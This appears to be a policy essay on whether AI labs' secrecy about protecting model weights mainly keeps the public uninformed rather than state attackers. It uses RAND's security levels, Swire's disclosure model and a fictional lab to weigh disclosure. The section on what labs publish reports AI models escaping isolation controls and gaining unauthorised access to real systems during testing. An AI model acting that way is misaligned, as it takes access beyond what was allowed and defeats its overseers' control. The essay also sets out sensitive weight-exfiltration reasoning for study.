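# Whether secrecy about AI lab security hides more from the public than from state attackers

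## What AI labs keep secret about their security, and from whom

The companies that build the most capable AI models tell the public little about how they protect them from theft. The usual reason is that describing a defence helps attackers get past it. Critics argue that secrecy fails against the attackers who matter most, a handful of intelligence services that learn how a lab protects itself anyway by breaking in, recruiting insiders, and studying its people, suppliers and systems. If so, secrecy mainly keeps legislators, investors and the public from judging whether the protection is any good. Defenders of secrecy answer that many thieves are less capable and would benefit from published details, and that even a strong intelligence service has to work to find out what labs don't publish. Others want labs to publish how strong their protection is but not how it works.

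The argument is about disclosing information on labs' defences, and nobody in it is asking labs to hand over the models those defences protect. Some companies release their models for anyone to download, which leaves no point in guarding particular copies.

### Model weights

A language model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, using an enormous amount of text, until the model gets good at predicting what comes next. The finished weights hold what the model has learned, and for the largest models they take up terabytes. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model.

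Model weights are worth stealing mostly because training a model costs far more than running one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that using a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Those figures are old now, but a thief still avoids paying for the data, the research and the training run. Besides the weights, according to RAND, the thief needs only computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, the plan by which the weights fit together. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from them anyway.

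A developer that serves its model over the internet can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this when a stolen copy runs on the thief's own machines. The thief might be a competitor who wants to save money on research, but might equally be a government or a criminal group that wants help the developer refuses to give.

Nobody can undo the theft of a model's weights, because the thief takes a copy and no one can establish how many further copies exist. The developer can't cancel stolen weights the way a bank cancels a stolen card. RAND counts one such theft of a leading model, and perhaps a second, citing press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

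Weights are in one respect easier to protect than a lab's other secrets, because terabytes take time to move and a security team can watch for the traffic, whereas an engineer can leave with an idea memorised. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), a company can centralise weights on secured servers, but its research know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people. Labs do not always use this advantage. The speaker in *Security*, a talk that the research group FAR.AI published, said that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected this to become less common.

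### Five grades of attacker, five levels of protection

A lab's security can only be judged against a particular kind of attacker. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, or routes that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories. Some involve hacking, such as exploiting software that a company forgot to update, but others require none, such as bribing an employee, sending a spy to apply for a job, tampering with a supplier's equipment or breaking in with weapons. Defending well against one category isn't enough, because a thief needs only one way in.

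The researchers then sorted attacks into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. Each grade has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5.

| Attacker grade | People and time | Budget | Who this typically is | Level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
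| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist groups; also insiders | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5 |

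The argument depends mostly on the three strongest grades of RAND's scale, OC3 to OC5. An OC3 operation starts with serious attack infrastructure but no foothold inside the target. RAND puts insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, in the same grade although they have far less money and skill, because they start with access and defending against them takes a comparable investment. OC4 attackers have state backing, which gives them legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. The leading cyber nations can run more than 100 operations of this size a year. OC5 attackers also have access that a state has built up over decades, and even the strongest countries mount only a handful of these operations.

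The scale grades operations, and a single organisation can run operations of different sizes. Here, a top-tier attacker is one of the few intelligence services able to mount an OC5 operation, whether or not it does so in a given case. A mid-tier attacker is skilled but has limited means. The term covers the criminal groups and corporate spies of OC3, plus less capable states, whose operations fall between OC3 and the low end of OC4. Insiders fit neither term well because they already know part of what the lab is withholding.

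How different are the tiers in practice? RAND's experts scored every vector for every grade, from 1 (at most a 20 percent chance that a single operation succeeds) to 5 (more than 80 percent). Social engineering, which means tricking staff into giving something away, scores 3 even for amateurs and 5 from OC3 upwards. Compare direct access to a large stock of zero-days, which are software flaws that attackers can use before the maker knows of them or has fixed them. That scores 2 at OC3, 4 at OC4 and 5 at OC5. Planting a spy as a job candidate scores 1 for everyone up to OC3, then 3, then 5. By the published scores, nine of the 38 vectors are this lopsided, with a 1 for all three lower grades and something higher for at least one of the state grades. (RAND's own text gives the number as eight.)

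These scores are for attacks on an average technology company at SL1, so they don't give the odds against a lab with much stronger security. "Success" means a real step towards the weights, which can fall far short of stealing them. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, where less evidence is public.

The security levels take their definitions from the attackers. A system at SL3 can likely thwart criminal syndicates and insiders. A system at SL4 can likely thwart most standard operations by leading state institutions. For SL5, RAND retreats to a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations, and the hedge is deliberate. Each level comes with a benchmark, a list of measures that the experts thought a minimum:

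- SL3 calls for two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely, and a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of staff, whichever is larger.
- SL4 calls for four such layers and a team of about 100. Hardware limits how much data can leave the place where the weights are, for example to 5 percent of the weights' size per year.
- SL5 calls for eight layers. Except for the copies that serve users, the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world.

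In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach and expected that achieving it would take help from the national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first revision of a standard for SL5 that developers can build towards.

RAND offers the levels as rough calibration and says they are not a compliance regime, though people often quote them as if they were certificates. Its experts agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 work, expects AI models to strengthen less-resourced adversaries. A level that stops criminal syndicates this year might therefore fail to stop them next year.

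### Four grades of information

Much of the disagreement about "transparency" in security comes from people using the word to mean different things. It helps to split the information into four grades. Suppose a fictional developer, Larkfield, has to decide what to put on its website.

- Posture is a statement of which attackers the lab is, and is not, protected against. Larkfield might write that it expects to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, and does not expect to stop the intelligence service of a major state.
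- A control list names the kinds of protective measure in use without saying how the lab has set them up. Larkfield might write that two people must approve any access to the weights, that staff log in with hardware keys, and that it limits how much data can leave its weight servers.
- Implementation detail covers how the measures work, where they apply and which products they use. Larkfield would now be writing that the data limit is 30 gigabytes a day per server, that a particular vendor's firewall enforces it, and that it applies to the research cluster in Oregon.
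- An open weakness is a known gap that the lab has not yet closed. Here Larkfield would admit that the limit does not work on the servers it rented last month, and that the fix will arrive in March.

The last three examples concern the same data limit, but publishing one is very different from publishing another. A senator who demands transparency may want only the first published, while a head of security who refuses may be thinking of the other two. They can argue without disagreeing about whether Larkfield should publish any particular statement.

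RAND's 2024 study can be quoted for either side, which shows how the confusion arises. It argues that policymakers need to be able to engage with companies about risk, which requires a shared understanding of how security measures translate into actual security. It also accepts that companies hold information they cannot responsibly share. From SL4 up, its benchmark calls for the lab to label the sensitive details of its weight security system as sensitive, store the documents securely, and avoid discussing the system outside secure places. The two recommendations are compatible if the shared understanding covers security posture and the sensitive details concern implementation.

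Some real announcements fall into more than one grade. Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the two companies issued a joint statement in December 2026 that they were bringing a security upgrade forward to 2027 "from several years out". Betz (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic accelerate encryption overhaul to 2027*, identifies the upgrade as post-quantum encryption, which should withstand quantum computers, and says the companies acted after unreleased AI models exposed mathematical flaws in internet security. The announcement belongs on a control list because it gives a planned measure and a date, but readers can also infer that the move away from older encryption will be incomplete until then, which comes close to disclosing an open weakness.

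### Who is on the outside

Legislators and regulators have to decide whether to impose legal security requirements on AI labs and, if so, how strict to make them. In a separate study of industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, RAND researchers found that a working compliance regime needs four things: capable leadership and institutions, requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it. A government that does not know how secure the labs are will have trouble choosing sensible requirements, and it cannot verify compliance without access to evidence.

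Investors have to value a company whose main asset a thief could copy in a single operation. Large customers have to decide whether to build their products and store their data on that company's systems. Unlike the general public, both have some bargaining power. A big enough investor or customer can ask for a private briefing under a confidentiality agreement and walk away if the answers are poor.

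The public's political decision is whether to support letting labs build more capable models before the labs can protect them. Members of the public have no contracts with the labs and receive no private briefings, yet they would bear much of the harm if somebody misused a stolen model.

Labs sometimes let an external reviewer read the full version of a document that they publish only with redactions (passages removed). The reviewer then publishes its own judgement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has done this for Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the company's internal text. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and made no redactions. The review examined whether Anthropic's models might act against the company's wishes, so it is an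 example of the method but does not cover how well Anthropic guards its weights.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

As of the end of 2026, Anthropic publishes which kinds of attackers its security is meant to stop and a list of the controls it uses. It has described the attackers since at least May 2025, when it said that its new security measures protected model weights against non-state attackers. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the attackers in and out of scope and ten named controls, with the caveats to some of the controls redacted. Anthropic keeps most implementation details internal, along with some unresolved weaknesses. Occasionally it withholds even the subject of a passage. For example, the contents list of its February 2026 report includes an appendix with the title removed,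 directly before a section on model weight security.

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026), OpenAI calls on governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. It also acknowledges that, during internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research infrastructure, along with systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic similarly acknowledges three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, which it traces to a misconfiguration inside a third party's test environment.

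Accounts like these are valuable, but they fall outside the four grades. They describe a weakness after it has led to a breach, and they do not tell a reader which thieves the lab could stop today. The public did not learn where both companies had been placed on RAND's scale until December 2026, when the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put them at or just below level three, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026).

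## The case that secrecy mainly keeps the public uninformed

Anyone outside Anthropic and OpenAI who wanted to know those ratings had to wait for a newspaper to print them. Critics of secrecy suspect that a top-tier attacker had no need to wait. Their case goes like this:

1. A top-tier attacker can learn how a lab defends its weights, by breaking into its systems, recruiting insiders, and studying its staff and suppliers.
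2. It has good reason to, because the weights are worth far more than the trouble of finding out how the lab guards them.
3. A published description of the defences therefore tells it little that it doesn't know or couldn't find out.
4. Legislators, investors and the public have no comparable means, so they know roughly what the lab chooses to tell them.
5. The lab's silence therefore falls mainly on outsiders, and only lightly on the attackers who worry everyone most.

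The conclusion is about who is harmed by labs' silence. Showing that labs should publish also requires an argument about how much harm publication does.

### Who holds which part

The oldest argument is that attackers already know what secrecy is meant to hide. *No Security Through Obscurity* (Moshirnia, 2018) traces it to 1853, when people feared that publications about locks would inspire a wave of lock-picking. The reply was that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them". Thirty years later Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing about military ciphers, made it an engineering rule that the enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system".

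Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, apply this tradition to AI. But Kerckhoffs and Shannon were giving design advice. An engineer who assumes that the enemy has the plans will build something that doesn't depend on hiding them. It doesn't follow that the enemy has the plans, or that the engineer should publish them. Hall and colleagues grant that hiding the workings of a well-built system may make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on this because it creates a false sense of security. They also say that their principles don't require disclosing every detail, and they are writing about openness in AI generally, not about how labs guard their weights.

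AI policy researchers Delaney and Acharya (2025) argue in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that stealing a finished model may look better to rivals than building one, because a training run costs close to $1 billion and needs chips that American export controls keep from them. They write that policymakers are "flying blind" and cannot verify the measures that protect unreleased models. They want the US government to require more transparency about the companies' security plans. However, they mainly ask for a better-informed government, and companies could inform officials without publishing anything. They also do not claim that foreign states already know the plans.

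Peter Swire, an American law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, comes closest to holding both halves of this case. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, a draft from 2001, he advised defenders facing a "determined, resourceful, and competent adversary" to assume that the adversary knows every flaw they do. He also imagined a government that kept everything about its computer security secret. The public would have no easy way to find out if it was protecting its computers badly, or to judge whether its security budget was too large or too small.

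That covers most of the five steps for government computers a quarter of a century ago. But Swire didn't conclude that defenders should publish everything. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), a post to a mailing list about disclosing security flaws, he contrasted the programmers' slogan that there is no security through obscurity with the wartime slogan that loose lips sink ships, and asked how disclosure could both improve and harm security. In the paper he announced there, he tries to work out when disclosure has each effect.

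### Four kinds of disclosure

According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a synopsis of the 2004 paper, Swire considers how much a disclosure will help attackers and how much it will help defenders. It can help attackers by tipping them off to something they would otherwise have missed, and defenders by showing them how to fix a weakness or alerting more of them to it. Rating each effect as "a little" or "a lot" gives four cases.

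| | Helps attackers a little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open Source | Information Sharing |
| **Helps defenders a little** | Public Domain | Military/Intelligence |

In the Open Source case, which is the programmers' ideal, anyone can read the code, thousands of people look for flaws, and attackers would have found those flaws anyway. In the Military case, publishing a map of a base's minefield helps the enemy without helping the base's own soldiers, since their officers could have told them privately where the mines are. Information Sharing covers information that both sides could use, such as the details of an attack that is spreading from bank to bank. The other banks need those details, preferably without the attackers listening in. Public Domain covers facts that everyone can already look up, so disclosing them makes no difference to either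 side.

In Swire's model, disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, when nobody can inform them without also informing attackers, and when nobody can order them to act. Almost none of this applies to an AI lab, which knows who its defenders are, can brief them privately, and can order them to fix problems by a deadline. Implementation details about a lab's defences therefore look like what the model calls Military information.

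Critics who say that top-tier attackers already know these details are in effect treating them as Public Domain. If they are right, publishing the details doesn't affect security, and any benefit to voters or investors justifies it. But the argument holds only for attackers who already have the information. A setting that an intelligence service learned about last year may be new to a criminal group, and with respect to that group it is still Military.

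Another argument for publication is that it helps the defence more than it first seems to. Swire's 2001 draft gives reasons why this happens more often with computers than with castles. Software is full of bugs, and the people best able to find them often work elsewhere. A lab runs a lot of ordinary software, and an outside expert who read its list of security controls might notice what was missing. Swire also thought that the advantage of publication would shrink if companies' own staff got better at finding flaws.

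### The pit covered with leaves

Swire explains when secrecy works using the example of a householder who digs a pit in the garden path, plants a sharpened stake at the bottom and covers it with leaves. The first trespasser may well fall in, but one who survives will step around it next time and may tell friends, who may post about it online. After that the pit protects nobody, whereas a high wall works just as well when everyone can see it.

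The value of hiding a defence depends on whether attackers can try repeatedly, how much they learn from each try, and whether they share what they learn. All three factors make secrecy less useful for protecting computers. Attackers risk their lives when they assault a walled city, but they can probe a firewall from anywhere at almost no risk or expense. In 2001, the US military was already reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computer systems.

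The householder can still dig several pits, so that somebody who gets past one may fall into the next. Filling in old pits and digging new ones at random also keeps attackers from using what they learned in earlier attempts. Regularly changing passwords and encryption keys works on the same principle.

Swire also makes an exception for surveillance, because secrecy about monitoring holds up much better under repeated attack than secrecy about barriers. Intruders learn where a pit is by falling into it, but they can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning it is there. For a lab, the exception would cover alarms meant to detect when somebody starts copying terabytes of weights.

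An attacker can repeatedly probe a lab's login pages and its employees' inboxes. The limits on what can leave the weight servers are harder to probe, because an attacker has to get inside before testing them and each test risks setting off an alarm. Swire gives a similar example of a power grid with several control centres, where small probes won't reveal how the whole system responds to a full attack. Keeping a defence secret ought to help more the deeper it sits in the lab's systems.

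The pit story also assumes that the defender survives the early attacks and improves. A householder who loses a television can dig a better pit, but a lab that loses its weights has lost them for good, so secrecy that works only once may still be well worth having. Swire also recognized that the case for secrecy is stronger where a single attack could cause an enormous loss. The draft's examples were military and nuclear secrets, but the same reasoning applies to model weights.

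### Do attackers really know already?

The claim that attackers already know what labs keep secret resembles the efficient capital markets hypothesis in finance, which holds that share prices already reflect the available information, so nobody can profit by trading on it. Hasbrouck (2015) distinguishes three versions. In the weak version, prices reflect all the information in past trading. In the semi-strong version, they also reflect company accounts, news and all other public sources. In the strong version, they reflect private information as well.

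Swire's 2004 paper applies this to security flaws. In a passage that the security writer Adam Shostack quotes in *Swire on Disclosure*, Swire says the Open Source camp has implicitly assumed the strong version, in which outsiders already know everything relevant and disclosing a vulnerability therefore doesn't help attackers.

That is a strong assumption. A hacker who finds a way into a lab may do best by telling nobody, whereas a trader who spots a mispriced share profits by buying it, which visibly moves the price. Swire's 2001 interviews with network security experts suggested that knowledge of attacks often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many attackers were following someone else's step-by-step script, and if a step failed, they did not know why.

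Even stock markets seem to fall short of the strong version when the secret is a security breach. Mitts and Talley (2018) compared companies that were about to announce a data breach with similar companies that weren't. They found unusual trading in derivatives tied to the hacked companies before the announcements, in both the volume traded and the number of contracts outstanding. Some traders apparently knew about the breaches before the public did.

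Shostack's more practical worry was that L, the variable in Swire's model for how much an attacker learns from each attack, is harder to estimate than Swire allowed. A defender who guesses too low will keep trusting a secret that attackers have already learned. Swire agreed, in a comment under the post, that L is often hard to estimate. Critics of secrecy have the same problem, since their argument needs L to be high and they have no better way of measuring it. Shostack pointed out that information about flaws moves through an underground market as well as public and restricted ones, and that it's hard to know how good the underground one is. It's also hard to know how good a foreign intelligence service's files are.

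He also suggested a weaker version of the claim, which I think helps the critics considerably.

Attackers can succeed with incomplete information. Swire accepted this in the same exchange, writing that a trader needs the best information in the market to beat it, while a hacker with an adequate picture can keep trying things until something works. To the extent that this is true, Swire wrote, there is less reason for secrecy.

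### Other reasons to keep quiet

Swire (2006), in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, argues that an organisation deciding what to disclose makes two largely independent assessments, one of how disclosure affects security and one of how it affects the organisation's competitive position. A company can therefore stay silent because silence helps it compete, even where publication would do security no harm.

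The 2001 draft gives the example of a dominant software company with 100 customers. Revealing something about its security would cost the company $100 in extra protection, while staying silent would cost each customer an extra $10. Disclosure would save the customers $1,000 in total, but the company may sensibly keep quiet because none of that money is its own. In a competitive market, Swire thought, customers would push the company to reveal more. AI labs do compete, so the example fits them imperfectly. But many of the people a stolen model could hurt aren't customers, so they can't pressure a lab by taking their business elsewhere.

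Embarrassment is another reason for secrecy. *SEC Cybersecurity Guidelines*, a study of American companies' risk disclosures that Hedge Fund Alpha republished, found that share prices generally fell when companies made new disclosures about cyber risk. Investors took the disclosures as a warning rather than as evidence of careful management. A lab that announced it could not stop an attack by a major state might expect a similar reaction, even if its silent rivals were no safer.

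Moshirnia describes a company that sold copy protection for music CDs. The researcher Alex Halderman discovered that anyone could disable it by holding down the shift key while the disc loaded. The company's share price fell by 25 percent, and it threatened to sue him under American copyright law. Moshirnia argues more broadly that copyright owners use the language of security to gain legal powers they would not otherwise have.

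Swire pointed out in 2001 that when a dominant company declines to reveal more, it may be describing the risks accurately or protecting its position, and outsiders will find both explanations plausible. Looking at what the company withholds can help distinguish them. A lab has an obvious security reason not to publish its firewall settings, but a weaker one for refusing to say whether it could stop a criminal gang, and an embarrassing answer would explain that refusal equally well. This is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove anything about a particular lab, which may have both motives.

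The problem remains if the information goes to a government. Swire thought agencies had even less reason than companies to be open, since they have no customers to reassure, and cited repeated studies finding that agencies classify far too much.

### What the argument leaves open

The argument starts from the premise that a top-tier attacker can learn a lab's defences, but its conclusion holds only if the attacker has already learned them or could do so easily. RAND estimates that even the strongest states mount only a handful of top-priority operations, so a service that could map a lab's defences may be occupied with other targets. Only the historical record can show how often such services have in fact learned their targets' defences.

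An attacker can also learn one part of a lab's security without learning the rest. For example, a foreign service that reads the purchasing department's email at Larkfield, the fictional developer with the 30-gigabyte daily limit on its weight servers, will know who made the firewall. But it may know nothing about the limit or the alarm that goes off at 20 gigabytes. Shostack would reply that the service needs to know only enough. That is fair, but a thief has to get in, find the weights, copy them and get them out unnoticed, and knowing enough to get in may not help with getting the weights out.

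The service's knowledge will also go out of date. Larkfield might change the limit in April, after the service's informant has left for another job. If Larkfield keeps an accurate description of the limit on its website, the service will learn of the change without needing a new informant. This is a much better objection to publishing implementation details than to publishing posture, because a lab can change its specific defenses every week without changing which attackers it expects to stop.

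The claim that outsiders have no comparable means is roughly right but too broad, and it fits ordinary voters best. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (2010) reports Swire's finding that large purchasers often get software companies to disclose more about their security than people assume. The traders whom Mitts and Talley studied were also outsiders, in a sense.

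Finally, showing that secrecy hides more from the public than from attackers doesn't settle whether a lab should publish. Suppose a new page on Larkfield's website would give legislators half of what they need to know and a top-tier attacker one percent. Silence would then hide far more from the legislators, as the critics say. But if that one percent lets the attacker get the weights out, Larkfield should not publish the page. A page might also teach attackers a great deal about a defense they still can't get past, and so do no damage.

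Larkfield also can't choose who reads its website. All five steps concern attackers who could have found the information themselves, but a criminal group that couldn't would be able to read the page too.

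## The case that published detail helps attackers

A criminal group planning to steal a lab's weights probably has no informant on the staff and no decades-old files on the lab's suppliers. It does have a web browser. Defenders of secrecy can concede that the strongest intelligence services already know a great deal, because much of their case concerns everyone else. They make four claims, and any one of them could hold even if the rest failed:

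- Mid-tier attackers cannot easily find out what a top-tier service can.
- States differ enormously, and only a few are top-tier.
- Even a top-tier service pays, in time and in the risk of getting caught, for whatever it has to discover.
- Facts that are harmless one at a time can combine into a useful picture.

### What weaker attackers can't easily find out

Larkfield, the fictional developer, lets each of its weight servers send out 30 gigabytes a day and has an alarm that goes off at 20. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and a criminal group has taken over one server. If the group knows what level triggers the alarm, it can copy 19 gigabytes a day and finish in about fifteen weeks. Otherwise it has to guess how much it can safely copy. Copying 25 gigabytes a day would set off the alarm on the first day, while copying one gigabyte a day would take five and a half years, by which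 time the model would be out of date.

The figure is worth hiding because Larkfield's limit is loose, and a lab with strong limits has less reason to hide them. Under the cap of 5 percent a year that RAND suggests for SL4, a thief who knew the exact number would still need twenty years to take a full copy, although RAND warns that a compressed or partial copy might be good enough.

Some people who think strong states are already inside the labs still withhold details from everyone else. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, write that all the leading American labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (by the Chinese Communist Party). Yet they blacked out passages of the public version and randomised the length of the blacked-out text so that its size would reveal nothing. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*,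 one set of missing details concerns an attack on a data centre that could cost as little as $20,000. That is a fiftieth of the budget RAND allows for an OC3 operation, so a great many people could afford to try it. The attack is sabotage rather than theft, but the same reasoning applies to theft.

Harris and Harris also withheld the name of a lab. A former official had told them that legislators would want to shut the work down if they knew how compromised it might be. A legislator who reads the public version learns that some lab may be seriously compromised, but not which one.

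Labs redact for mixed reasons too. In the public version of its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which deals with misuse rather than theft, Anthropic says the internal version has more detail on "information that could enable threat actors", proprietary information, and analyses it is still refining. Only the first is necessarily withheld for security.

Mid-tier attackers can learn some of what a lab hides. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even amateurs could exploit misconfigured systems, trick staff or take advantage of former employees. Their greatest worry was human intelligence, including employees who let things slip in casual conversation or conference talks. They were discussing research ideas, but an engineer could mention an alarm threshold just as easily. Harris and Harris likewise call Silicon Valley gossip a surprisingly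 reliable source for anyone who knows the right people. Defenders of secrecy can accept all this, because they need only claim that most mid-tier attackers usually haven't learned what the lab hides.

### Most states are not top-tier

The claim that state attackers already know the details of lab security is much broader than the claim that China does. Rob Joyce, as director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency (NSA), counted Russia, China, North Korea and Iran as the four major hacking powers, according to SecurityWeek's *NSA’s Rob Joyce Explains ‘Sand and Friction’ Security Strategy*. He also said that almost every nation in the world had invested in hacking for intelligence purposes, and that China's activity was far greater than everyone else's combined.

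Even those four differ widely in resources. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends 10 to 20 percent of its military budget on cyber operations, or about $400 million to $800 million. A single OC5 operation can cost up to $1 billion over several years, so a country with that budget would have to give up a lot else to mount one.

Dozens of governments have less to spend than that, and many might want a copy of a model they could never afford to train. A small country's intelligence service could learn from a page on Larkfield's website what it would otherwise need an agent to find out, and it was never going to recruit one.

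### What strong services pay

In 2016 Joyce, then the NSA's top hacker, told a conference that his teams "put the time in" to know a network better than the people who designed it. Critics of secrecy can reasonably quote him as evidence that strong intelligence services learn a target's defences. But he was also describing work that takes time, and people who spend a year studying Larkfield can't spend that year studying another target.

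Cyberattacks can be very expensive. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Brundage notes that Stuxnet, the malware used against Iran's nuclear programme, reportedly cost around a billion dollars. Reconnaissance would account for only part of that figure, which covers the entire operation.

RAND's researchers give a reason to expect smaller savings. States reuse the tools they build, so one more attack costs them far less than developing the capability did. This is true of a flaw in widely used software, but not of the threshold on Larkfield's alarm, which is useful only against Larkfield. An intelligence service has to pay for that kind of knowledge again with every new target, and publication would provide it for free.

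Attackers also risk being discovered. RAND's researchers point out that each use of a widely useful flaw may expose it and spoil it for other operations. If Larkfield names its firewall, an attacker can buy the same model, practise on it and touch the real one only once, rather than having to probe the real network, where defenders may notice.

RAND's benchmarks are meant to make such probing dangerous. At SL3 they include decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alarm when anyone opens it, and most employees don't know where the decoys are. Many of RAND's experts thought decoys ineffective. At SL4 the lab also runs monitoring systems that most staff cannot see. But RAND also tells defenders at SL3 to assume that an attacker may have studied the system for longer than its developers did, and to give outside testers the design and the code. In effect, RAND advises labs to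 hide parts of their defences while building them to withstand exposure.

Joyce wanted to put "sand and friction" into foreign operations so that hackers would not get "free shots on goal", and he relied largely on publicity to do it. American agencies issued joint warnings that exposed the attackers' tools and told organisations how to protect themselves. He therefore agrees that making a strong attacker's work harder is worthwhile, but his approach doesn't support keeping quiet about defences in general.

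In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) wants the government to enforce secrecy. He argues that requiring labs to disclose their safety plans cannot protect them from Chinese espionage, because labs are more like private nuclear facilities than drug companies. For intermediate-risk models, he would combine mandatory transparency with state-enforced secrecy for the most sensitive assets, such as weights, new algorithms and architectures. For high-risk models, he wants a classification system that treats both the models and the methods of building them as state secrets, security clearances for staff, and government audits of data centres.

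Arnold has written extensively about the harms of excessive government secrecy, so he doesn't support secrecy here by reflex. But his list covers what a thief would want to steal, not descriptions of how labs guard it. Larkfield could keep its architecture classified and still tell the public which attackers it expects to stop. Under Arnold's audits, the government would learn whether the protection was any good, but voters would have to trust the government's account.

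### When harmless facts add up

Intelligence officers use the term "mosaic theory" for the worry that items of little or no use alone can become significant when someone combines them. David Pozen, then at Yale, traced the theory's legal history in a 2005 article whose abstract appears in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*.

CIA officers learn from their first day that pieces of information can reveal something sensitive when combined, even if none of them is secret in the usual sense, according to the national security law site Lawfare. It gives the example of an adversary who combines university enrolment records, flight data, conference attendance lists, credit information and questions people ask on social media about medical conditions. Together, these can show who has access to sensitive information and might be open to recruitment.

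Something similar happened to Anthropic on a small scale in April 2026. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to its Mythos model on the day the company announced plans to offer it only to a limited number of companies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They had apparently guessed the model's web address from the format Anthropic used for its other models, The Next Web reported. One of them also worked for a third-party contractor, which helped the group gain access, Fortune (2026) noted. The group used the model without permission but, as far as these reports go, did not take its weights.

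Defenders of secrecy can point out that a seemingly harmless naming convention helped people who were not spies. But the group learned the convention without any published account of Anthropic's security, and a company can hardly hide the format of addresses that outsiders already use. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, Anthropic should not let access depend on an address that outsiders could guess.

The mosaic theory can justify withholding anything. In *The Mosaic Theory*, the lawyer Jaffer (2010) considers it uncontroversial as a fact about the world, but observes that people usually offer it as an argument. According to Just Security, the American government has invoked it more and more often since the September 2001 attacks to resist requests for documents. When an official says that a fact might matter in combination with other facts he also can't reveal, outsiders can't check the claim.

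A lab that uses the argument should at least be able to describe a plausible combination of details. Larkfield could do this for the name of its firewall, which would be more useful to someone who had seen the version in a job advertisement. It would struggle to describe one for the statement that it doesn't expect to stop a major state.

The mosaic claim, that attackers can piece together separate details, also applies to different attackers from the claim about what criminals can't find out. An extra detail is most valuable to an attacker who already has many of the others, and that is more likely to be a top-tier intelligence service than a criminal gang. Even if such a service already knows nine-tenths of a lab's defences, as critics say, it may badly want the last tenth.

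### A calculation with two tiers

Published detail can do harm even if the strongest attackers almost always have it already. A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how. Nobody has measured the real numbers.

Suppose Larkfield is thinking of publishing its implementation details. For each tier of attacker, let *n* be the number of attempts a year and *q* the chance that an attacker already has the details. Let *p0* be the chance that an attempt succeeds without them, and *p1* the chance that it succeeds with them. Attackers who already have the details gain nothing from the new page. The others, a share of 1 − *q*, see their chances rise from *p0* to *p1*. So:

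Added thefts a year = sum over tiers of *n*(1 − *q*)(*p1* − *p0*)

| | Top tier | Mid tier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year (*n*) | 2 | 40 | 42 |
| Chance the attacker already has the details (*q*) | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Success rate without the details (*p0*) | 0.20 | 0.002 | |
| Success rate with the details (*p1*) | 0.30 | 0.006 | |
| Expected thefts a year before publication | 0.580 | 0.096 | 0.676 |
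| Thefts that publication adds | 0.020 | 0.144 | 0.164 |
| Expected thefts a year after publication | 0.600 | 0.240 | 0.840 |

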